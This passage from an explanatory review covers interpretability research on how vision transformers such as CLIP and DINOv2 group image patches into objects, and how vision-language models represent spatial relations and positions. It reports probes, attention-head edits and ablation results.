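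The residual stream must contain the same-object signal despite its low scores, because heads compute their queries and keys from it with linear maps. The scores are low because simple similarity between whole tokens doesn't isolate that signal.

### Attention addresses

Patches of one object don't have to attend to each other to show that they belong together. They can also read from the same place. Sabri and colleagues define a patch's attention address as the average position it attends to:

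$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_i = \sum_j \tilde{A}_{ij}\,\mathbf{p}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_j$ is the row and column of patch $j$, and $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ is the attention from patch $i$ to patch $j$, rescaled so that the weights on image patches add up to 1. If a patch splits its attention equally between the patches at row 3, column 4 and row 3, column 6, its address is row 3, column 5, even though it doesn't attend to the patch there.

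In the chosen DINOv2 attention head, parts of the same person, such as the head and the torso, tended to have similar addresses. On matched pairs of body parts, the address separated individuals with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for the residual stream. Appearance can't explain this, because when the researchers pasted two identical zebras into a photograph, each had its own address. Moving one zebra shifted its address by 4.7 patches on average and the other's by 1.0.

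Proximity alone also doesn't explain the addresses. In CLIP, they gave an AUC of 0.744 on matched pairs, compared with 0.519 for attention that depended only on distance and 0.524 for attention maps taken from another image.

The separation of the zebras and the late merging of identical cars in DINOv2-Large seem to conflict, but they can both be correct. The head that separates the zebras is at a depth of 0.82 in a smaller model, while the merging in DINOv2-Large was strongest in the last layer. The quadratic probe's training data also contained few pairs of objects from the same category, so training put little pressure on the probe to separate them.

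### Redirecting a head

To find out what sets the address, Sabri and colleagues averaged a head's keys at each position over many images. This cancels much of the content and leaves what depends on position. In DINOv2, a quadratic function of row $r$ and column $c$ captured 91% of the variation in these averages. Multiplying a patch's query by the function's coefficients gives a map of where the patch would read if keys contained only positional information:

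$$F(r,c) = \alpha r + \beta c + \gamma r^2 + \delta c^2 + \epsilon rc$$

The researchers call these five numbers the patch's spatial request. In 215 photographs with several people, they took a patch on person A and replaced the request in its query with that of a patch on person B. Before the edit, the DINOv2 head gave A 50 percentage points more of its attention than B, and afterward it gave B 22 points more than A. Random edits of the same size that left the request unchanged had almost no effect.

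The same edit turned a 54-point lead for A into a 31-point lead for B in CLIP. It also reversed the preference in SigLIP, but there the request predicted the movement of the address poorly. SigLIP's head sends about a third of each patch's attention to a single patch, an attention sink, and the prediction became much better when the researchers left out the two most-attended patches.

This is causal evidence about where one head attends, but it doesn't show that the rest of the network treats the patch as part of person B. In DINOv2, two later heads that also separate individuals shifted slightly towards B but still attended more to A. The effect on any later judgement about the objects is unknown.

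### Early heads that follow contours

Some heads respond to cues other than position. Tartaglini and Lepori call the early heads that favour continuous outlines "Gestalt continuity heads", after the school of psychology that studied how people group parts into wholes. They score each head by dividing its attention to a patch when the outline is intact by its attention when the outline is broken. Attention fell steadily as they slid the patch out of line.

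The same heads tended to stand out on filled blobs, open curves and photographed objects, and the scores on different kinds of image had an average correlation of 0.66. Untrained networks had no such heads beyond layer 0, so the sensitivity comes from training.

Tartaglini and Lepori also trained the quadratic probe on images of two blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart. The blobs are identical in colour and shape, so similarity doesn't help to separate them. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the probe was 91.3% accurate, compared with 50.1% for always giving the more common answer. When the researchers rotated or rearranged the patches to break the outlines, accuracy was still 81.3%. Most of the signal survives without continuous outlines, and proximity probably provides much of it. The ten-point drop may overstate the role of outlines, because the training images had no broken outlines.

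In CLIP ViT-B/16, most of the continuity heads are before layer 4, where the probe's accuracy also peaks. This is the closest match to the within-object attention peak at layer 3, and this encoder had no same-different training.

### Which colour goes with which shape

Grouping patches is only part of what a same-different judgement needs. A red square beside a blue circle has the same colours and shapes as a red circle beside a blue square, so a network must also keep track of which colour goes with which shape. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure this as binding information:

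$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

$O$ is the list of objects in the image, such as "red square", and $Z$ is the network's representation. $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects, in bits, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known.

The test images each contained 18 objects, which left 39.9 bits of uncertainty. In DINOv2-Large, the best probe recovered 19.4 bits (48.5%) from the CLS token and 36.8 bits (92.2%) from the patch tokens. The patch tokens therefore keep nearly all the information needed to compare objects in a crowded image, while the CLS token loses about half. The same-different images are much easier in this respect because they contain only two or four objects.

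Huang and colleagues also compared CLIP ViT-L with DINOv2-Large, using the CLS token together with the average of the patch tokens. They counted only the binding information that goes beyond knowing which colours and shapes are present. On simple coloured shapes, CLIP kept 47.7% of it and DINOv2 kept 41.8%. CLIP was ahead on three of the four datasets, although its same-object probe had been less accurate on ADE20K. An encoder can therefore be worse at one kind of binding and better at another. Like other probe results, these figures don't show how much of the information the encoders use.

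### Why the depths differ

The results for CLIP can be set beside the within-object attention that Lepori and colleagues measured after fine-tuning:

| What peaks | CLIP encoder | Images | Layer | Depth (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-object attention | ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | Flat shapes | 3 of 0–11 | 0.27 |
| Quadratic probe | ViT-B/16, frozen | Identical blobs | Before 4 of 0–11 | Below 0.36 |
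| Quadratic probe | ViT-L/14, frozen | Photographs | 15 of 0–23 | 0.65, with a flat curve |
| Best head on matched pairs | ViT-B/16, frozen | Photographs | 8 of 0–11 | 0.73 |

Model size can't fully explain why the signal peaks at different layers. The blob probe and the matched test used the same released CLIP ViT-B/16, but the signal peaks before layer 4 in the blob probe and at layer 8 in the matched test. This difference must come from the images, the measure or both.

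The type of image probably matters a lot. A blob has one colour and a sharp edge, so a few layers of local processing may be enough to group its patches. The flat shapes in the same-different tasks are more like blobs than like people. A person's head and shoes look different and can be far apart, so grouping them may require recognising the person first. But image type can't be the full explanation, because within-object attention in the fine-tuned CLIP still peaked at layer 3 on photorealistic scenes.

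The measures also capture different properties. Any head that attends to nearby patches can have high within-object attention, but a head does well on matched pairs only if it distinguishes individuals at equal distances. Layer 3 could therefore be where CLIP's attention is most local, and layer 8 where one of its heads best separates two people. That head is also hard to describe as global in the main study's sense, because its 54-point preference means that a patch gives at least 54% of its attention to its own person on average. However, a person covers far more of the image than a four-patch star.

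A peak in a probe's accuracy also doesn't mark the layer where the information first appears. Huang and colleagues prove that later layers can't add binding information that earlier layers lacked, but can only make it easier to read. A late peak may therefore reflect where the information is in a form that suits a quadratic probe.

None of this rules out a perceptual stage at layer 3 for simple shapes, but in photographs CLIP may not have finished separating objects when it starts comparing them around layers 5 and 6. Running the matched test at every layer of the fine-tuned network would show how much object separation exists before the comparison.

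### Why the studies disagree about MAE

| Test | Model size | MAE | CLIP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K pairs, accuracy | Large | 76.3% | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| COCO pairs, AUC | Large | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Identical blobs, accuracy | Base | 99.0% | 91.3% | 50.1% |
| Matched COCO pairs, AUC of attention | Base | 0.765 | 0.746 | 0.50 |

MAE does badly in both tests of large models but better than CLIP in both tests of base models. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds a third favourable result for MAE at base size, though it did not include CLIP. It tested people and encoders on whether two dots on a photograph were on the same object, with the distance between dots matched across same-object and different-object pairs. A readout from MAE was correct 80.7% of the time, below DINOv2 (89.0%) but above the original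 DINO (76.5%) and two supervised vision transformers (70.6% and 72.2%).

Besides the difference in size, the two unfavourable tests used pairs that were not matched for distance or category. MAE is trained to fill in missing patches without classifying what they show, which would put it at a disadvantage where category is a strong clue, as on ADE20K. Category does not help any encoder tell apart identical blobs or two zebras, so MAE does not have that disadvantage there.

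This still doesn't explain the AUC of 0.54. Proximity alone gave 0.79 on unmatched COCO pairs in Sabri and colleagues' test, and MAE's tokens receive position vectors like those of the other encoders. The probe barely beats guessing, so it apparently failed to pick up even proximity. Singal used one layer and one probe for each model in this comparison, so the choice of layer or the probe's training may partly explain the low score.

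The same-different experiments used a base-size MAE, and at that size MAE separates objects at least as well as CLIP does. Its lack of clear stages after fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to come from an inability to tell objects apart.

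## Objects and relations in released CLIP and in vision-language models

Released CLIP can group patches into objects, but it doesn't necessarily represent how the objects are related. It often fails to tell a caption that states a relation, such as "a cup on a table", from one with the relation changed. Vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model, can answer many questions about relations. Some of them also process objects before relations, although the order depends on the task.

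### Where CLIP could lose a relation

If CLIP picks the wrong caption, the image encoder may not have computed the relation. The relation could also be present in the patch tokens but missing from the pooled image vector, which CLIP compares with the caption's vector, or it could be missing from the caption's vector.

In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) tested CLIP ViT-B/32 on two benchmarks that pair each image with a right and a wrong caption. CLIP chose correctly 51.8% of the time on the relation test of ARO, where the wrong caption reorders the words of the right one. On SugarCrepe, it scored 61.5% when the wrong caption swapped two objects and 69.3% when it replaced the relation. Guessing gives 50%, and people score at least 97% on both SugarCrepe tests.

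The pooled image vector contains some information about relations. Tartaglini and colleagues trained probes on released CLIP's image output, and these usually distinguished "same" pairs from "different" ones. But their images showed only two objects, and sameness is a different relation from "on" or "left of".

### What the text encoder keeps

Garg and Shani tested the text encoder separately, using Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with human-labelled objects, attributes and relations. They converted up to five labelled relations per photograph into simple sentences, then changed either one object's colour (such as "red" to "blue") or one spatial relation (such as "on" to "beneath").

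A linear probe learned to name the colour or relation from CLIP's text vectors for the original captions. The researchers then measured how often it named the new one in the edited captions:

$$\text{score} = \Pr(\text{probe names the new concept}) - \frac{1}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the number of options (12 for colours and 16 for relations), and random guessing scores zero on average. A score of 0.070 for relations means the probe was right for about 13% of the edited captions. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on word counts, which ignore word order but always include the edited word.

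| What the probe reads | Colour | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.332 | 0.372 |
| CLIP's final text vector | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| Average of all the caption's tokens | 0.309 | 0.093 |
| Tokens of the edited word only | 0.917 | 0.930 |

CLIP's text vector keeps 94% of the word-count signal for colour but only 19% for spatial relations. The relation is almost perfectly readable at its own tokens, so most of the loss happens when the encoder combines the caption into one vector. (Reading the word "beneath" at the position of that word is easy, though, and doesn't show that the encoder represents what is beneath what.)

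Long captions explain part of the loss. With only the edited sentence as the caption, CLIP kept 98% of the signal for colour and 52% for relations. The 19% figure therefore overstates the problem for the short captions people often use with CLIP, but a large gap remains.

The text vector also has little information about which object has which role in a relation. Garg and Shani swapped the objects in sentences such as "cat on mat", and a probe could tell the original sentences from the swapped ones with only 57.4% accuracy. Even this may overstate how much information the vector has about word order, because the probe could also use plausibility. For example, a cup on a table is more plausible than a table on a cup.

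In another test, the researchers compared each photograph with its original caption and an edited one. When the edit changed a relation, CLIP scored the original as more similar to the photograph in only 34% of cases. This is well below 50%, so some of the new wording probably raises the similarity whatever the picture shows. The two text vectors are nearly identical (average cosine similarity 0.992), so even a small bias toward certain words could decide which caption scores higher.

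But a weak text representation doesn't fully predict the benchmark results. SigLIP, a similar model trained with a different loss, had the highest accuracy of three such models on SugarCrepe's replaced relations (70.6%) but the lowest probe score for spatial relations (0.038). The text encoder clearly loses relations, but the image encoder could still contribute to the errors.

### Reading CLIP's patch tokens with a language model

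LLaVA and similar vision-language models pass CLIP's patch tokens to a language model through a small connecting network. They bypass CLIP's text encoder and pooled image vector, so they can use information that neither preserves.

In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) examined several such models, all built on CLIP ViT-L/14. Their test was to identify parts of objects, such as a cat's ear, in 2,840 labelled regions of photographs. At each layer of the language model, they converted a patch's state into a ranking of all the words in the vocabulary and looked up the rank $r$ of the part's name. With $V$ words in the vocabulary, the score is

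$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log V}$$

Three of the models averaged around 0.8 or higher on the best patch in each region. For a vocabulary of 32,000, a score of 0.8 corresponds to about eighth place.

The researchers then blocked attention between the part's patches and the rest of the image. Blocking it only in the language model lowered the scores slightly, so CLIP's patch tokens already contained most of the information. Blocking it only in CLIP left the scores fairly close to normal, because the language model could combine the patches itself. Blocking it in both networks lowered the scores a lot.

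This second ability makes it harder to draw conclusions about CLIP from the success of vision-language models. If LLaVA correctly answers a question about a relation, CLIP may have supplied the relation, or the language model may have inferred it from the objects. Takishita and colleagues also tested parts rather than relations between separate objects, but they cite earlier work that attributes some of CLIP's apparent visual weaknesses to pooling and the weak text encoder.

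The evidence is therefore strongest for a failure in the text encoder. To test the image encoder, one could train probes for "on", "beneath" and other spatial relations on CLIP's patch tokens and on its pooled image vector, using the same photographs. Pooling would be the problem if only the patch tokens contained the relation, and the image encoder itself would be the problem if neither did.

### Matching objects or matching relations

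Minegishi and colleagues used a version of RMTS adapted from research with children to test whether vision-language models go from objects to relations. The model sees two sample images labelled with a nonsense word, such as "XXX", and must choose which of two other images is also an "XXX".

For example, one sample might show three blue circles in a small-large-small pattern, and the other three red triangles in the same pattern. The relational match shows green squares that also follow this pattern. The object match reuses circles and triangles from the samples but breaks the pattern. Neither choice is wrong, so the researchers report how often a model chooses the relational match.

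In the main experiment, each image contains three objects. Their colours follow one of five patterns, such as "all the same" or "only the middle one different", and so do their sizes. This gives 25 relations, which the researchers used to make 729 trials. They ran each trial with the candidates in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" scores 50%.

Larger models generally chose the relational match more often. In the Qwen3.5 family, the rate was 50.0% for the 0.8-billion-parameter model (0.8B), 77.3% for the 4B model and 89.3% for the 9B model. Children show a similar shift from object matches to relational ones as they grow older. The models weren't simply choosing the image whose objects all had the same shape, because removing this cue changed the rates by at most two percentage points in the six models tested.

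To look inside the models, Minegishi and colleagues took the residual stream at the last token of each image and measured the similarity between every pair of images. At each layer, they correlated these similarities with two ideal patterns, one for grouping by relation and one for grouping by objects. Here is an example with invented similarities:

| Pair of images | Similarity | Relational pattern | Object pattern |
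|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 and sample 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample 1 and relational match | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Sample 2 and relational match | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Sample 1 and object match | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Sample 2 and object match | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Relational match and object match | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

These similarities correlate at 0.94 with the relational pattern and −0.19 with the object pattern, so this layer would mainly group the images by relation.

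In the 4B and 9B models, the object score was higher than the relational score in the early layers. The relational score overtook it at a depth of about 0.45 in the 4B model and 0.30 in the 9B model, then stayed higher. In the 0.8B model, the object score was about 0.6 to 0.8 throughout, and the relational score was about −0.6. Minegishi and colleagues call the early pattern an "object circuit" and the late pattern a "relational circuit", but they didn't trace how the components within each circuit work together.

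The two scores are not fully independent, because their ideal patterns have a correlation of −0.5. A layer that groups images strongly by objects will therefore almost always have a negative relational score. The 0.8B model grouped the images by objects at every depth but chose the object match only half the time, so this grouping doesn't determine the answer.

### Testing the heads behind the choice

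Minegishi and colleagues tested individual attention heads in another model, Gemma-4-26B. They ran the same trial twice, first with the relational match as image A and then with it as image B, and copied one head's output at a time, at the final token, from the second run into the first. The head that most supported the relational match was in layer 28 of 30, and the one that most supported the object match was in layer 12. In each of five more models, the strongest relational head was in the second half of the network.

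The researchers also set the most important relational heads to zero. Zeroing the top one reduced how often Gemma-4-26B chose the relational match from 100% to 86.7%, and zeroing the top three reduced it to 50%. When the model with three heads zeroed wrote out its reasoning before answering, the rate returned to 100%, so the model could reach the relational answer without these heads.

These results show that the heads matter for direct answers, but the heads may not represent the relation. The two runs differed in which letter was the relational answer, so a head that carries "answer A" or "answer B" would pass the same test. A head near the end of the network could easily do this. If an object circuit were competing with a relational one, removing the relational heads should push the choices towards the object match, below 50%. A model that always gave the same letter would also score exactly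 50%.

A further experiment makes it less likely that the heads only affect the choice of letter. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the model must produce a grid of colours. Removing the three relational heads reduced the share of correct cells more than removing three random heads, both in Gemma-4-26B and in a 31B model. But the researchers didn't choose the random heads from the same layers, so some of the difference could come from the heads' depth in the network.

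The order in these models resembles the one in fine-tuned CLIP, but the stages themselves differ. The language model's first layer receives tokens that an entire image encoder has already processed, so a depth of 0.30 or 0.45 doesn't correspond to a layer in CLIP. The early "object" stage also means only that images with similar objects have similar representations, whereas within-object attention in CLIP measures whether patches of an object exchange information.

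### Finding a position before retrieving features

Other tasks produce what looks like the opposite order. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, showed Qwen2-VL-7B an image of six coloured shapes with a caption describing five of them, and had it describe the sixth. At the last token of the caption, the sixth object's position was clearest in layers 19 and 20, while its colour and shape were clearest in layers 23 to 27. The researchers concluded that the model first locates the object and then uses that position to retrieve its features.

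They tested this on images with two objects by copying the outputs of attention heads at the last token from a source image to a target image. When the objects had swapped places in the source image, heads mainly in layers 18 to 21 carried over the position and made the model favour the wrong object. When the source image had a new object in the same place, heads mainly in layers 21 to 27 carried over its colour.

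If the model uses positions to find an object's features, changing the position signal should lead it to another object. Assouel and colleagues therefore edited the keys of the image tokens, which determine what attention finds. They averaged the difference between the keys at positions A and B over many images, which removes most of the information about particular objects. They then used this difference $D$ to swap the two positions:

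$$K'_A = K_A + D, \qquad K'_B = K_B - D$$

When asked for the colour of the object at A, the edited model gave the colour of the object at B. The edit was 93 to 99% effective from layer 21 onwards, where the model retrieves features, but much less effective when applied only to earlier layers.

The position-first order is compatible with an object stage in the image encoder, because it describes when information reaches the last word of the caption, not when the network first computes it. The image tokens must already contain an object's colour and shape before that word can retrieve them.

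The order differs between words in the same caption. At the tokens that describe the objects already listed, features came first and position came later, peaking between layers 5 and 15. The model apparently uses the named features to locate those objects, then identifies the remaining position and retrieves the features there.

Weak position signals also explain some mistakes. When the objects shared colours and shapes, the model did worse and its representations of position were less clear. Assouel and colleagues replaced the weak signal at the last token with the average signal for the same position from images with more varied objects, which recovered about half of the lost accuracy. With nine objects, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, compared with 99% for the varied images. With 16 objects, it rose from 59% to 70%, compared with 79% for the varied images.

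### What the vision encoder contributes

The position signals could come from the image encoder or from the language model. To find out which, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*. A typical image showed three coloured squares in a row, and the model had to name the colour of the square to the left or right of the middle one. All five models represented the target square's place in the row before its colour. Qwen2-VL-7B represented the place in layers 20 to 22 and the colour from layer 23, which closely matches the earlier result.

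Probes decoded each square's place in the row almost perfectly from the tokens that the image encoder passes to the language model. They also gave consistent predictions on blank background. For example, they classified tokens above and below the left square as "left", so the position information formed vertical strips across the image.

Cui and colleagues tested whether the language model uses these strips by swapping the left and right positions while keeping the colours the same. In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping only the squares' tokens didn't reliably change the answer. Swapping the squares together with their background strips did, even when done before the language model's first layer. An edit limited to the objects can therefore miss much of the information about their arrangement.

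The language model can also compute the order itself. To remove the encoder's position information, the researchers replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square shown alone in the centre, and replaced the background tokens with those of an empty image. Accuracy in Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 100% to 60%, still above the 33% expected from guessing. Swapping only the squares' tokens then did reverse the answer, but only in layers 11 to 20, apparently because the language model had formed its own representation of the order there.

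Pixtral-12B was an exception. Swapping the strips affected its answers only in layers 8 to 17 of the language model, the same layers where it seemed to build its own order. Its accuracy on the squares was only 55% even without edits, which would make sense if its image encoder gives it little usable position information.

### When position becomes a relation

A token can encode that it is on the left of the image without encoding that its object is to the left of another one. This distinction matters because image encoders receive position information directly. Gemma's encoder, a SigLIP model, adds a position vector to every patch at the start, as CLIP does. In Gemma's encoder, the strips were already present at layer 0, before any attention.

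Cui and colleagues separated the two kinds of information by shifting the row of squares so that the right-hand square in one layout appeared in the same place as the left-hand square in the other. A probe trained on both layouts can't classify a square there correctly from its position alone, because the label also depends on where the other squares are.

Position alone would allow an accuracy of about 83% in this test, because four of the six squares across the two layouts are in unambiguous places and the probe would be right about one of the other two on average. At layer 0 of Gemma's encoder, accuracy was 80.8%, close to this limit, and it rose to 92.4% at layer 5 and 99.3% at layer 10. The encoder therefore starts with positions and adds information about the objects' order over its first layers.

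This is some of the clearest evidence here that an image encoder computes a relation without same-different fine-tuning. However, the relation is order in a row, and none of the five models uses the CLIP encoder from the main study. Researchers could easily test released CLIP with the same shifted layouts.

### Strengthening the position signal

To test whether position signals also matter in photographs, Cui and colleagues added the directions learned by their probes to all the image tokens, using the same strength for every question. Accuracy on left-right and above-below questions rose from 60% to 77% in Qwen2-VL-2B and from 53% to 65% in Gemma-3-4B. Adding random directions raised accuracy to 65% in Qwen2-VL-2B and 56% in Gemma-3-4B.

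The gains are probably smaller in practice. The reported accuracies match the original score plus the repaired mistakes, with nothing subtracted for correct answers the edit might have made wrong. The researchers also chose the edit's strength using the same mistakes it was meant to repair. When they chose it on separate examples, the edit repaired 32% of Qwen2-VL-2B's left-right mistakes and 38% of its above-below mistakes, compared with 16% and 19% for random directions.

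It is also unclear why the edit works. The formula adds the same vector to every image token, so the differences between left and right tokens don't change at that point. The vector may instead make the language model rely more on position in general. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) offers a related explanation for spatial errors, in which large image embeddings drown out position signals in the attention mechanism. Rescaling the embeddings improved spatial reasoning in its experiments.

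### The comparison with the visual cortex

Lepori and colleagues see a loose parallel between CLIP's two stages and the visual cortex, drawing on Kreiman and Serre's *Beyond the feedforward sweep* (2020), a review of feedback in biological and machine vision. Thomas Serre also co-wrote the CLIP study. For about the first 150 milliseconds after an image appears, signals mostly travel forward from lower to higher visual areas. This is enough for quick judgements such as whether a picture contains an animal. Feedback connections then become more important, and Kreiman and Serre suggest that judging spatial relations, or whether unfamiliar shapes are the same, may depend on them.

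CLIP shares only this order, since its encoder has no feedback. However, a network can do the same computation without feedback. Kreiman and Serre explain that one can "unfold" a recurrent network, which reuses its connections over several steps, into a feedforward one. A single recurrent layer that runs for $N$ extra steps is equivalent to $N+1$ feedforward layers with identical weights. CLIP's later layers could therefore, in principle, do some of the computation that feedback does in the brain.

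Each layer in CLIP has its own weights, and every image passes through the same 12 layers, whereas a recurrent network can take more steps when a problem is harder. Kreiman and Serre describe a task in which a network must decide whether a line connects two markers. Feedforward networks needed more layers as the lines got longer, but a single recurrent layer with far fewer parameters outperformed all the feedforward networks tested.

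This example also shows that CLIP and the brain may divide the work between stages differently. Following a line is a form of grouping, which belongs to the perceptual stage in CLIP, but Kreiman and Serre cite it as something that recurrent connections do better than a single forward pass. The brain may therefore do part of the work of finding objects after the first sweep. Kreiman and Serre also stress that the split between the two phases is only approximate.

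Vision-language models have something closer to feedback when they write out their reasoning, because each generated word becomes part of the input for the next. This could explain why Gemma-4-26B recovered after losing its three strongest relational heads. But the model feeds back words, whereas feedback in the visual cortex can directly change activity in earlier visual areas.
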